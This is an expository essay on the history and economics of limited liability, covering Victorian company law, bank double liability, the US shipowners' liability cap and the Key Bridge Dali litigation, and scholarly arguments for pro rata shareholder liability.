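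Suppose shareholders put £10,000 into a company that makes £3,000 a year for four years, and they take all of the profit as dividends. In the fifth year the company loses £20,000. Its capital covers half the loss, and creditors bear the other £10,000. The shareholders have received £12,000 in dividends, so they are £2,000 ahead even though the venture lost £8,000 overall. With unlimited liability, they would have had to pay the creditors the £10,000.

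Lowe relied on publicity, which partly answers this, because a lender who can see that a company keeps no reserves can charge more or refuse to lend. Overstone and Monteagle did not trust lenders to be careful during a boom. They predicted a crisis like the one in 1825, and thought the country already had plenty of capital but too few people competent to manage it.

### How far risky ventures figured in the debate

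Both sides discussed risk, but helping people undertake dangerous ventures was not the main case for the Acts. Bouverie, arguing for a companion Bill on partnerships rather than the company Bill, said that an inventor needed a backer, and that no backer should have to stake an entire fortune on an untried machine. The MP George Muntz replied that James Watt had succeeded under the existing law because he had a bold partner, and would have done worse under "a few ignorant donkeys" on a company's board.

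John MacGregor came closest to the usual story. He asked what man with £140,000 would risk all of it in one ship instead of putting £10,000 in one, £12,000 in another and so on. This argument for spreading risk depends on limited liability, because an investor who divides the money among twelve ships, each owned by a company with unlimited liability, puts the entire fortune behind the debts of all twelve companies.

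Speakers more often connected limited liability with the size of an enterprise. Even opponents of the Bill such as Strutt and Archibald Hastie accepted it for railways, docks and canals, which needed more capital than one person could supply. Bouverie asked what would have become of the £285 million invested in railways without limited liability. Only 43 of the 914 companies registered since 1844 were in shipping, compared with 234 in gas. In his protest against the Bill, Overstone objected that companies would take "risks which no person would otherwise venture to encounter".

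The creditors in these speeches are lenders and traders. Lowe's principle assumed a bargain acceptable to "both parties", and Mill's assumed that outsiders could keep away from the company. Overstone wanted to protect people who had lent money or supplied goods. Neither side's main argument covered people whom a company might injure without having dealt with them. Injury claims did exist, and Harris notes that shareholders in unincorporated companies were exposed to them, but claims large enough to bankrupt a major company came much later. LoPucki dates the rise of tort liability in the United States to the 1960s and 1970s. The freedom-of-contract argument could at most justify limiting what shareholders owed to banks and suppliers, but the Acts also limited what they owed to strangers the company injured.

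### Partly paid shares and reserve liability

Victorian shareholders with limited liability could still owe large sums, because companies commonly issued partly paid shares. The buyer paid part of the price at first and the rest whenever the directors called for it. Canal companies had started this practice because they needed money gradually as construction went on, but it also gave creditors some security. When critics of the 1856 Bill asked for more protection for creditors, Richard Malins replied that shareholders in a failed company would have to pay their calls in full (Hansard, 26 May).

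Some canal and railway companies initially called up only 10 to 20% of the share price. By the third quarter of the century the usual figure was 50 to 70%, and it averaged 70% in Harris's sample of companies for 1897. The holder of a £100 share in an average company might therefore still owe £30. This unpaid capital was weak security for creditors because directors could call it in and spend it while the company was still trading, leaving nothing to call when it failed.

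The 1855 and 1856 Acts excluded banks, which could not register with limited liability until 1858. Many kept unlimited liability after that, including the City of Glasgow Bank, which failed in 1878. Its shareholders had to cover its losses from their own property, and many were ruined.

Parliament responded with the Companies Act of 1879, which made it easier for unlimited banks to convert. The Act introduced reserve liability, a sum that shareholders owed only if the company became insolvent and went into liquidation. Directors could not spend this money beforehand, so reserve liability solved the main problem with partly paid shares. Many banks set the reserve at one or two times the value of the shares, which amounted to double or triple liability. The table compares these arrangements for one share with a face value of £100, using illustrative amounts.

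| Arrangement | Paid before the failure | Most the holder can still owe | Can directors call for it earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully paid share | £100 | nothing | no |
| Partly paid share | £70 | £30 | yes |
| Fully paid share with an equal reserve | £100 | £100 | no |
| Share in an unlimited company | £100 | all the company's unpaid debts | depends on the company's rules |

By 1889, none of the British banks in the survey Harris uses still had completely unlimited liability. In England, 62 banks had reserve liability and 40 had full limited liability. Reserve liability lasted in British banking until the mid-1950s.

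### The last American exceptions

American banks had a similar rule, but by law rather than by choice. The National Banking Act of 1863 made each shareholder in a national bank liable for the face value of the shares "in addition to the amount invested in such shares". Most states imposed the same rule on the banks they chartered. (Whether it made bankers more careful is a separate question, which comes up later.)

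Congress removed double liability for new national banks between 1933 and 1935, and repealed the remaining provision for existing banks in 1959. Harris reports that historians usually give the Great Depression and the introduction of federal deposit insurance as the main reasons. Carney adds that regulators also began to monitor banks' solvency comprehensively. Depositors lost their claim on shareholders' property but gained a government guarantee and closer supervision of the banks.

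California was the main exception outside banking. Its constitutions of 1849 and 1879 imposed pro rata liability. The state had already grown faster than most of the country when it abolished the rule in 1931.

Elsewhere, much of the move to full limited liability came from companies themselves. They stopped issuing partly paid shares, partly because uncalled capital had come to be seen as poor protection for creditors, and outside banking they gave up voluntary double and triple liability. Harris thinks that nobody has studied the timing well enough, and warns against assuming that full limited liability won because it was the most efficient rule. Watson sees less of a break with the past, arguing that the late nineteenth-century company resembled the early chartered corporations more closely than it did the unincorporated companies that came between them.

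The comparisons of limited liability with steam and electricity date from this period of convergence. In 1911 Nicholas Murray Butler, the president of Columbia University, told New York's Chamber of Commerce that the limited liability corporation was the greatest discovery of modern times, ahead of both. Shareholders in America's national banks still had double liability then, and Californian shareholders were still liable for their share of a failed company's debts.

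## The separate limit for shipowners and the Baltimore bridge collapse

Maritime law has its own cap on liability, which lawmakers openly adopted to encourage investment in shipping. The cap limits what the shipowner owes, even if the shipowner is a wealthy company, whereas ordinary limited liability protects only a company's shareholders. In the United States, the cap is usually the value of the ship after the accident plus its freight (the money it earned on that voyage).

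Suppose a company owns ten ships worth $50 million each. One of them causes $400 million of damage and is left worth $5 million. If the company has no insurance and no other debts, then under limited liability alone, the victims can collect the full $400 million from the value of its fleet. With the maritime cap, they share $5 million and the company keeps its other nine ships.

### From cargo to collisions

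The U.S. Supreme Court traced the history of shipowners' limited liability in *Norwich Company v. Wright* (1871). The Dutch jurist Grotius had written that people would not invest in ships if a captain's acts could make them liable without limit, and that Holland therefore held owners liable only up to the value of the ship and freight. A French ordinance of 1681 let owners end their liability by abandoning both. Valin, a commentator on the ordinance, thought the risk of losing the ship was enough to make an owner choose a reliable captain.

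Britain adopted part of the rule in 1734, after a court held a shipowner responsible for cargo that the captain embezzled. The Act's stated aim was to increase the number of ships and avoid discouraging merchants from investing in them. The US Congress passed its Limitation of Liability Act in 1851, after courts made the owners of two burned ships, the *Lexington* and the *Henry Clay*, pay for lost cargo. *The Infamous "Titanic" Law and the Key Bridge Collapse* (Patel, 2025) quotes a congressional report that gave the 1851 Act's purpose in almost the same words as the British statute.

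The question in *Norwich* was whether the American cap applied to strangers as well as to contract creditors, such as people with cargo on board. A steamer had sunk a schooner in Long Island Sound, and lawyers opposing the cap argued that Congress had meant to relieve shipowners only as carriers of goods. They pointed out that the Act let the parties agree to more or less liability, which the owners of two colliding ships have no chance to do.

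The Court disagreed. It said the Act's main purpose was "to induce capitalists to invest money in this branch of industry", and thought this purpose applied equally to collisions. It also compared the cap with limited liability, without which it believed many mining and manufacturing enterprises would be impractical. The opinion is clear evidence of what the judges thought the law was for, but they had no figures showing that investment in ships depended on it.

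The U.S. Supreme Court considered the same collision again in *The City of Norwich* (1886) and ruled that the ship should be valued after it sank. The steamer had been worth $70,000 before it burned and sank. Its owner later raised it for $22,500, after which it was worth $25,000, so the wreck on the seabed was worth $2,500. Claims came to nearly $150,000, which left claimants with less than two cents on the dollar. The owner also kept $49,283 of fire insurance. Under Britain's rule, which valued the ship just before the accident, the claimants would have shared $70,000.

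After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, its owner, the White Star Line, invoked the American Act. Patel reports that the Supreme Court allowed this in 1914, and that the company then settled claims of $16 million for $664,000, about four cents on the dollar. The company settled before a final trial, so no court decided whether it met the Act's conditions.

### The owner's privity or knowledge

An owner can use the cap only if the accident happened without the owner's "privity or knowledge", which roughly means that the owner neither took part in the fault nor knew about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (2024), courts usually require the claimants to prove first that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident. If they succeed, the owner must prove that it lacked privity or knowledge.

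To keep the cap, owners must choose a competent crew and fix defects that reasonable diligence would reveal. Without the diligence requirement, an owner could keep the cap by never inspecting the ship. An owner usually keeps the cap if a competent crew makes a navigation mistake. When the owner is a company, courts look at what its managers knew, including a superintendent responsible for the part of the business where the accident arose.

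In one case that the Congressional Research Service describes, a fishing vessel hit an oil platform because its captain kept a poor lookout and misused the radar. The owner had no protocol for using the anti-collision alarm, but the captain had a spotless record, and the court let the owner cap its liability. The owner of a cargo ship that hit the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, killing 35 people, was denied the cap. Some of the crew held invalid licences, and the owner had an unwritten policy of telling them to disobey certain maritime regulations.

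Claims for death and injury get somewhat better treatment. In these cases, for some types of vessel, what the captain knew before the voyage counts as the owner's knowledge. If the ordinary cap is too low to pay everyone, the Act provides a separate fund for death and injury claims. The fund must be at least $420 per ton of the ship, or about $40 million for a ship of 95,000 tons.

### The *Dali* case

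The *Dali*, a container ship of about that size, lost power while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Six construction workers died, and shipping at the port stopped. On 1 April the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to clear them of liability or cap it at about $43.7 million. Their petition halted all related lawsuits and forced claimants into a single proceeding.

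Federal investigators traced the blackout to one loose signal wire and concluded that the disaster was entirely preventable, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). Although an owner might well not know about one loose wire, Patel reports that the faulty connection had caused several power failures in the days before the crash. Maryland argued that the owner should have corrected the problem before the ship sailed.

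It was also unclear whether Synergy could use the cap at all. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *Without Limits?* (2026) that a ship's manager generally cannot, unless it controls the ship so fully that the law treats it as the owner. Judge James Bredar found that the facts about Synergy's control were in dispute and left the question for trial.

That trial was due to start on 1 June 2026 and last sixteen days. Two days before the start date, the companies asked for a delay. They had settled most of the claims by then, and only 11 of the original 54 remained. *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that Bredar expressed frustration but postponed the trial indefinitely.

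The city and county of Baltimore agreed to the delay because they thought a criminal conviction would settle the matter. Federal prosecutors had indicted Synergy and one of its port superintendents. Later in June the ship's chief engineer admitted committing a federal safety violation by hiding a hazard before the power loss, as Soisson (2026) reports in *Key Bridge collapse probe*. The engineer's admission might not defeat the cap, because an engineer is a member of the crew. A superintendent's knowledge would be more damaging, because a superintendent can be senior enough for a court to treat what they knew as the company's knowledge.

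### The Robins Dry Dock rule

Most of the remaining claimants had lost money because the port or the bridge was closed, and none of them owned the bridge. On 25 August 2026 Bredar dismissed most of their claims without deciding whether the cap applied. He relied on *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 Supreme Court case about a dry dock that had carelessly damaged a ship's propeller and put the ship out of service for two weeks. The Court refused a claim for the profits lost during that time. Courts took from the case the rule that a claimant cannot recover economic losses caused by negligence unless the accident damaged property in which the claimant had an ownership interest.

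The dismissed claimants included longshoremen who lost work, a sugar refiner and a shipping line whose vessels could not reach their berth, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. The city can still claim for a damaged water main under the river, and the county can try to prove that it owned the shoreline where debris landed. Four cargo claims also survived, according to Simpson (2026) in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*.

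The *Robins* rule is a third kind of protection. The cap and limited liability both restrict how much of a debt claimants can collect. Under *Robins*, Grace Ocean owed the longshoremen nothing for their lost wages, so they would have received nothing even if the company had unlimited money and its shareholders had unlimited liability.

### Who paid for the bridge

| Claimant | Result by September 2026 |
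|---|---|
| State of Maryland | $2.25 billion settlement |
| Maryland's insurer | $350 million settlement |
| US government | settlement of just over $100 million |
| Families of the dead workers, and the injured survivors | settled for undisclosed sums |
| Cargo owners | several settled; four claims continue |
| City and county of Baltimore | water main and shoreline claims continue; most others dismissed |
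| Longshoremen and businesses with unsettled economic claims | dismissed |

ABA Journal's *Settlement reached in shipping crash that destroyed Baltimore's Key Bridge* gives the insurer's figure. If the three known settlements do not overlap, they total about $2.7 billion, more than sixty times the proposed cap.

Insurers probably paid most of the settlement, although Maryland did not announce their share. Shipowners generally get liability cover for large ships from protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers they own. Witherington reports in *The Bridge is Falling* that the clubs jointly buy reinsurance that raises cover to as much as $3.1 billion per ship. The Maryland Attorney General's Office says it examined the companies' resources and insurance limits before concluding that it could not get more from them. The amount of insurance therefore seems to have limited the settlement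 much more than the ship's value did.

But $2.25 billion is only about half the cost of a new bridge, which Maryland officials put at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. The state also plans to sue the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, which federal investigators blamed in part for the power loss. Grace Ocean and Synergy have sued Hyundai too. The Maritime Executive reports in *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere* that a Pennsylvania court dismissed their case on 3 August because it thought another court would be more suitable. They have appealed, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*.

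The companies probably would not have paid so much if they had been confident of keeping the cap. But the cap may still have reduced what they paid, because Maryland would have had to share $43.7 million with the other claimants if the court upheld the cap at trial. The companies admitted no wrongdoing in the settlements, and no judge has ruled on privity or knowledge. The remaining claims could still lead to a ruling, though they may be too small to justify a trial on the cap.

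### Whether to keep the Act

The case for repeal is that shipowners now have other protection. The Congressional Research Service quotes courts that call the Act "anachronistic" and a product of the time before corporations and modern insurance were common. Squire Patton Boggs notes that a separate company often owns each ship. If the ten ships in the earlier example belonged to ten companies, limited liability would protect the other nine ships even without a maritime cap.

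Repealing the cap would still matter to victims because of liability insurance. An insurer ordinarily pays only what the shipowner owes, so if the cap reduces a $400 million debt to $5 million, the insurer pays $5 million. The cap now protects insurers at least as much as investors.

Supporters of the Act agree that insurance is central but draw the opposite conclusion. One commentator cited by the Congressional Research Service predicts that repeal would raise premiums substantially, because insurers write policies assuming that owners can limit their liability. This is probably right, but the money would come from shipping companies and their customers instead of from the people whom ships injure. The same commentator argues that repeal would disadvantage American shipowners, because most other shipping nations have some limit. That argument is weaker, because foreign shipowners can also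 use the Act in American courts and would lose the same protection.

One compromise is to keep the cap but raise it. Many countries follow a 1976 international convention that bases the limit on a ship's tonnage, so the limit does not fall when the ship is wrecked. Witherington proposes $3,000 per ton, a figure from American oil pollution law, and calculates a limit of $585 million for the *Dali*. That calculation uses the ship's loaded weight of 195,000 tons, but the oil pollution law counts gross tons, which measure a ship's internal volume. The *Dali* measures roughly 95,000 gross tons, which would make the limit about $285 million. The available insurance would easily cover either limit, but both are far below what the companies agreed to pay.

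The House of Representatives voted in 2010 to repeal the cap, but the Senate did not act. In 2022, Congress removed certain small passenger vessels from the Act. It did so after a fire on the dive boat *Conception* killed 34 people and the boat's owners sought a limit of $0 because it was a total loss. After the Baltimore collapse, two members of Congress proposed raising the limit for foreign ships, to as much as $854 million for the *Dali*, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Bill would force Dali owners to pay up to $854 million*. Squire Patton Boggs thinks Congress may amend the Act but is unlikely to repeal it.

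Shipowners still use the separate limit. On 13 November 2026, the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt* hit a docked river cruise ship with about 240 people on board in New Orleans, and the tanker's owners have asked to limit their liability. *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports their lawyers' argument that the tanker was in "good order" and its steering failed "sudden and without warning". Records show that the tanker had lost all electrical power the previous December, so a court may have to decide how much its owners knew.

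## The case for keeping limited liability

Lawmakers capped shipowners' liability because they feared that investors would otherwise avoid ships. The modern defence of limited liability for shareholders starts from a similar fear, but since the 1960s legal scholars and economists have explained in more detail what might go wrong without it. They mostly compare limited liability with joint and several liability, the usual rule for partnerships. Several of their arguments are much weaker when the alternative is pro rata liability, and others apply only to contract creditors.

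### Small stakes and large fortunes

The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1967 that a public company with many small shareholders could not exist without limited liability. As Easterbrook and Fischel summarize the argument, every share would put its owner's whole fortune at risk, so wealthy people would be reluctant to make small investments. Those who did invest would buy shares in fewer companies and watch each one more closely. Harris objects that widely held companies existed long before modern limited liability.

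Manne's argument is most convincing about diversification, which means spreading money over many companies. Suppose an investor has $100,000 to put into shares, plus a house and savings worth $400,000. Each company is worth $1 billion, has no insurance, and has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm, unrelated to accidents at other companies. (Real disasters on this scale are much rarer.) Such an accident makes the company's shares worthless and leaves $4 billion unpaid.

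| Rule | $100,000 in one company | $1,000 in each of 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | 1% chance of losing $100,000 | 98% chance of losing $3,000 or less |
| Joint and several liability | 1% chance of losing up to $500,000 | 63% chance of losing up to $500,000 |
| Pro rata liability | 1% chance of losing $500,000 | 98% chance of losing $15,000 or less |

With limited liability, the investor loses $1,000 a year on average in either column. But a risk-averse investor, who would accept a lower average return to avoid a very large loss, will prefer to hold 100 companies, because more than three will rarely fail in the same year.

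Joint and several liability reverses this advice, because the failure of any one company can cost the investor everything. With 100 companies, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail. Carney explains that diversifying leaves the largest possible loss unchanged but makes it more likely. Even if creditors pursued this investor after only one failure in fifty, the yearly chance of ruin would be about 2% with 100 companies, compared with 0.02% with one.

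Under pro rata liability, diversification works again. An investor with $1,000 in a $1 billion company owns a millionth of it and owes a millionth of the $4 billion, or $4,000. Each failure therefore costs the investor $5,000, including the shares. The investor's average loss is five times higher than under limited liability because the rule shifts to shareholders a loss that the people injured by the company would otherwise have borne.

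Hansmann and Kraakman think ordinary investors could bear unlimited liability. They calculate that someone with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in a company that caused a catastrophe would lose about $25,000, a serious loss but comparable to one from a fall in the stock market. They add that people accept unlimited liability whenever they drive a car, and that few buy unusually high insurance cover. Investors with too little money to diversify could use mutual funds. Carney, in a survey of the literature, objects that funds are easy targets for creditors and that the cost might make them uneconomic. Hansmann and Kraakman estimate, though, that a fund with 0.2% of its assets in the failed company would lose only 1%.

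### A share that is worth the same to everyone

Halpern, Trebilcock and Turnbull argued in 1980 that an organized stock market needs limited liability, because without it the value of a share would depend on who owned it. Suppose two people are each considering $10,000 of shares in a company that has a 1% chance of failing with enormous debts. The first has $1 million in other assets and the second has $20,000. If creditors could take everything, liability would cost the first buyer $10,000 on average, and the second only $200. The first should therefore pay nothing for shares that the second would buy at almost the full price.

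Without limited liability, the wealth of the other shareholders would also matter, because an investor with rich co-owners is less likely to have to pay the whole debt. Easterbrook and Fischel add that people can buy at the market price without much research of their own only because everyone trades on the same terms.

They also apply the argument to takeovers. If managers run a company badly, its share price falls, and a bidder can buy control cheaply and replace the managers. This threat gives managers a reason to do better. But bidders are usually much richer than the shareholders they buy from, so they would have more to lose under joint and several liability, especially if the company was already in trouble.

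Easterbrook and Fischel notice a gap in the argument about markets. Traders in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, can also lose more than they put in, but brokers and clearing houses guarantee the trades and the market works. Companies could perhaps buy similar guarantees for their shareholders, but a guarantor might also run out of money, and then its own shareholders or creditors would bear the loss.

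Pro rata liability mostly avoids the problem without a guarantor. Each share carries the same potential debt whoever owns it, so it can have one price. Hansmann and Kraakman allow a small exception, since shares would be worth slightly more to people who would go bankrupt before paying their part.

The takeover argument is stronger. Without limited liability, a bidder who bought 51% of a company would also take on 51% of any unpaid damages, and could not diversify that risk away. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that fewer people would buy large stakes in risky companies and that managers there would face less supervision, which they call "arguably a real social cost". They expect this cost to be small compared with the benefit of making companies pay for the harm they do, but they measure neither. The concession matters because a large shareholder in a hazardous business may be the only owner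 with enough influence to insist on safety. But with limited liability, such a shareholder has little financial reason to care about damage beyond what the company can pay.

### Watching the managers and taking risks

Without limited liability, shareholders would have more to lose, so they would spend more time and money watching the company. Easterbrook and Fischel think much of this effort would be wasted, since people who hold small stakes in many companies lack the expertise and incentive to supervise managers. Under joint and several liability, shareholders would also have to watch each other, because if a rich shareholder gave away assets or sold to someone poorer, everyone else's exposure would rise.

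Pro rata liability removes the reason to watch other shareholders, because each pays only their own part. Shareholders would still monitor accident risks more closely, but Hansmann and Kraakman consider that useful and note that liability insurers already sell assessments of these risks.

Carney is more doubtful, because shareholders in public companies depend on managers for information about what could go wrong. Hansmann and Kraakman rely on the share price instead of on individual shareholders. Analysts would study the risk of accidents, the price would reflect it, and managers would respond to the price. But they also say that today's managers give little weight to disasters ten or twenty years away, and Carney thinks that if so, it is unclear how markets would do better. The share-price mechanism probably works best for dangers outsiders can already recognize, such as an oil company's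 old tankers, and worst for a product whose harm nobody suspects yet.

The last benefit Easterbrook and Fischel describe is that limited liability makes it easier for companies to pursue risky but worthwhile new ventures. Suppose a company can spend $10 million developing a product that has a one-in-five chance of earning $100 million and otherwise earns nothing. On average the project gains $10 million. Diversified shareholders want the managers to try it, because the gains of some companies will make up for the failures of others. If unlimited liability forced investors to hold only a few companies, they would want managers to reject projects like this, and society would lose the benefit of them.

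This is a good argument against joint and several liability, but it depends on investors being unable to diversify, and they can diversify under a pro rata rule. It also assumes that the project is worthwhile after counting everyone's losses. If the product would do an average of $15 million of uncompensated harm to strangers, rejecting it is right. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that companies may take on too many such projects, and call this "a real cost of limited liability".

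### Bargains with lenders and suppliers

Some economists have argued that limited liability makes no difference to what a company pays for capital. Shareholders accept a lower return because they risk less, but lenders charge more for their extra risk, and the two effects cancel out. Easterbrook and Fischel reply that limited liability reduces the total cost of supervision. A bank that lends to several firms in an industry may be good at judging major decisions, such as building a new plant. It also doesn't need to know how rich the company's other lenders are, whereas shareholders under joint and several liability would have to investigate each other's wealth.

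Defenders' best evidence is that limited liability has survived even though companies could easily give it up. Lenders to small companies often demand personal guarantees from the owners, so such contracts cannot be too difficult to write. If shareholder guarantees were worth their cost in large companies, lenders and shareholders would presumably have agreed on them too.

In *Corporations and Limited Liability for Torts*, the libertarian writer Stephan Kinsella quotes a similar argument from Robert Hessen, that limited liability is an implied contract to which creditors consent. In Hessen's view, creditors can tell from the letters "Inc." after a company's name that they can claim only against its assets, and a creditor who dislikes this can ask for more.

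These arguments are persuasive about lenders, but they cannot justify limited liability towards tort creditors, who never had a chance to demand a guarantee. Their lack of a guarantee is therefore not evidence that they would have agreed to go without one.

### Whether passive shareholders are responsible

Kinsella makes a separate argument about torts, which he also finds in Hessen. If a FedEx driver carelessly runs someone over, the driver caused the injury. The company is liable only because the law makes employers answer for what employees do at work. Kinsella says that anyone who wants to hold the shareholders liable as well must explain what they did.

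Kinsella rejects three possible reasons for holding shareholders liable. He argues that ownership is not enough, because a person who lends a car to a friend is not obviously responsible for the friend's bad driving. Providing money is not enough either, since someone who buys Exxon shares from another shareholder gives Exxon no money, while its customers give it a great deal. Shareholders also have too little influence, because they only elect the directors, who appoint the officers, who hire the staff, and lenders or unions often have more say. He concludes that the burden of proof is on those who would make shareholders pay.

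Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, reaches a similar conclusion from an American court case about a chemical spill. A manufacturer had filled a railway tank car with a toxic, flammable chemical, which leaked near Chicago. The court refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable for shipping the chemical, because reasonable care in transport could have prevented the leak. Schley compares shareholders, who supply capital, to the manufacturer, and directors to the railway. Directors decide how much capital and insurance the company keeps, so Schley argues that shareholders should be liable only if they control those decisions and make them carelessly.

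The analogy has a weakness. A careless railway can be liable for a spill, but directors who leave a company with too little money do not ordinarily owe its victims what the company cannot pay. If the shareholders do not owe it either, the threat of liability that the court relied on is missing.

Hansmann and Kraakman respond to the argument that shareholders lack control by noting that shareholders already lose money, through the price of their shares, whenever the company pays damages. If lack of control excused them from paying what the company cannot, it should excuse them from this loss too, which would mean that public companies should have no tort liability at all. Kinsella might accept that conclusion, because he doubts that employers should automatically be liable for what their employees do, but most people think a company like FedEx should pay when its employees injure someone.

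A defender of limited liability could reply that shareholders agreed to risk only the price of their shares. That is a fair objection to imposing a new debt on people who have already invested. It is less convincing for future investors, who would know about pro rata liability when they bought and could pay less for the shares.

It isn't obvious who should bear the burden of proof. Hansmann and Kraakman put it on defenders of limited liability, as Edward Strutt did in 1855. When a company can't pay for an injury it caused, the loss falls on either a passive shareholder or the injured stranger. Both may be blameless, but only the shareholder stood to profit from the business.

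The argument from responsibility may justify limited liability for passive investors, but not for owners who direct the company themselves. According to Kinsella, Hessen thought that if company law favoured anyone, it was one-person and closely held companies, whose owners would normally be liable for their own actions.

Easterbrook and Fischel's economic case is also weak for companies run by their owners, who do not need protection from the cost of monitoring managers. Making a parent company liable for its subsidiary's debts would not expose any individual to unlimited liability either. Easterbrook and Fischel still oppose doing so automatically. If a large taxi company put each cab in a separate subsidiary and courts always combined the subsidiaries' assets, firms with a single cab would have an advantage, because only they could limit what an accident might cost them. The business might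 then shift to small firms, which tend to carry less insurance.

### How often victims go unpaid

Schley argues that uncompensated tort victims are rare because lenders, insurers and managers restrain the company. Lenders usually require a borrower to keep reasonable insurance, since an unsecured lender would have to share a failed company's assets with its victims. Insurers charge more for riskier behaviour. Managers want the company to be insured because they could lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, and they cannot spread that risk across many companies as shareholders can.

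In 1990 the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman that it had about 350,000 liability policies with businesses outside the Fortune 500, and estimated that only about 100 claims a year used up the full cover. That estimate may understate how often losses exceed the cover, because victims often accept less than the policy limit when the company has little else to pay with. Even so, the figures suggest that limited liability does not come into play in most accidents.

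The restraints are weakest for the largest losses. A lender wants enough insurance to protect its loan, which may be far less than the victims would need, and a secured lender gets paid before them anyway. Schley acknowledges that the biggest borrowers may not have to promise to insure, and regards their size as sufficient protection, but the asbestos bankruptcies show that size is sometimes not enough. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, most companies in 1990 could not buy more than $400 million to $500 million of liability cover at any price. Easterbrook and Fischel also recognize that insurance excludes very large losses, and that a company may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra for the risk of bankruptcy than to insure fully.

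Schley also expects that shareholder liability would raise the cost of capital only slightly, because companies already insure against most of what they might owe. Kinsella says insurance could cover the shareholders too and "life would go on". Easterbrook and Fischel think the choice of rule probably matters little where insurance markets are well developed. If they are right, pro rata liability would not drive investors away from ordinary companies, but it would also help few of those companies' victims. The choice matters mainly for companies that could do more damage than their assets and insurance would cover.

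## Whether stock markets and growth depended on it

Nicholas Murray Butler ranked the limited liability corporation above steam and electricity in a 1911 speech, saying that "they would be reduced to comparative impotence without it". *The Economist* wrote in 1926 that future historians might give the unknown inventor of limited liability "a place of honour with Watt and Stephenson". *Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein 2000) notes that the magazine had opposed limited liability in 1854 because it thought businesses could already get any benefits by contract.

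Butler claimed that industry needed limited liability. A weaker claim is that it helped, perhaps by making capital cheaper or shares easier to trade. Neither claim settles whether removing it today would do harm, because savers and companies now plan around it. There is good evidence that industry could grow without limited liability and mixed evidence on how much it helped, but almost no direct evidence on what removing it would do now.

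### Growth before general limited liability

Britain had a large corporate economy before the Acts of 1855 and 1856. In 1694 the Bank of England raised £1.2 million from 1,520 subscribers, although neither its charter nor its Act of Parliament limited their liability. Harris counts 61 joint-stock companies in 1811 and 216 in 1834. The total face value of their shares grew from £90 million in 1810 to £240 million in 1844.

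So large companies could spread before Parliament offered limited liability to everyone. But many of the biggest, including railways, had obtained it through their own Acts, so these figures do not show that investors would have bought the shares without limited liability.

Massachusetts and New York are a closer comparison. Shareholders in New York's manufacturing companies had double liability from 1811, while those in Massachusetts generally had unlimited liability until 1830. If fear of liability kept money out of factories, New York's factories should have grown faster. Harris cites the legal scholar E. M. Dodd, who concluded in 1948 that New York's textile industry grew no faster or larger than that of Massachusetts.

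This is decent evidence that cotton mills did not need limited liability, but the two rules may have differed less in practice than on paper. Carney reports that Massachusetts courts were hostile to the liability statute and read it narrowly. The states also differed in too many other ways for the comparison to rule out a moderate effect. Weinstein cites a 1986 study by Forbes that found limited liability improved access to capital in early nineteenth-century New England. Both findings could be right, since mills may have raised money more easily after the change even if they were not badly short of it before.

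The number and size of companies don't settle whether growth depended on limited liability either. Carney reports that more companies registered after the British Acts, but some of them may have been existing businesses changing their legal form. A German study that Carney cites found that new firms with limited liability tended to be larger than those without it. That could be because limited liability helps firms grow, or because people planning a large business are more likely to choose it.

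### Trading shares that carried unlimited liability

Theorists predicted that joint and several liability would ruin a stock market, because a share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one. Britain's unlimited banks are a good test of this, since their shareholders were jointly and severally liable. Acheson, Hickson and Turner (2010) compared nineteenth-century banks under different liability rules. According to *Does Limited Liability Matter?* (Koskinen, Nguyen and Pandes, 2021), they found that shares in the limited banks were no easier to buy and sell than shares in the unlimited ones.

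A share market can be liquid even if rich people are unwilling to take part in it. The economist Walter Bagehot asserted in 1862 that only people of modest means would buy shares in an unlimited bank. Such people could trade readily with each other because they had little to lose, but they would offer the bank's depositors little security. Evidence from Scotland suggests that Bagehot exaggerated. According to Carney, unlimited banks there told depositors nothing about their assets and instead gave them a list of shareholders, which would have done little to attract depositors if the shareholders were poor. These banks also held most of Scotland's banking assets.

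Unlimited liability apparently made capital more expensive for the Scottish banks. Carney cites research showing that their shareholders earned higher returns than those of limited banks, as one would expect if investors wanted payment for the extra risk. The unlimited banks also had less capital relative to their assets. Around the start of the nineteenth century, the limited banks were on average ten times as large as the unlimited ones. This size difference is weak evidence, because the limited banks were probably the few with state charters, which may have helped them grow in other ways.

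American banks show a similar pattern under a milder rule, double liability, which about half the states imposed on bank shareholders by the early 1850s. *Double Liability at Early American Banks* (Bodenhorn, 2015) partly supports the theorists. It found that banks with this rule had more concentrated shareholdings, but that the rule had little effect on the liquidity of their shares.

The longest-lasting example is American Express, a joint-stock company whose shareholders had pro rata liability. It began in 1850 and adopted limited liability only in 1965. *Don't Buy Shares without It* (Weinstein 2008) describes it as apparently the last publicly traded American firm with unlimited liability. It had as many as 25,000 shareholders, and Carney reports that a 1995 study by Grossman found no lack of trading and no strange prices in its shares. According to Koskinen and colleagues' summary of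 Weinstein's results, the shares became less risky when the company adopted limited liability, but shareholders gained no detectable value.

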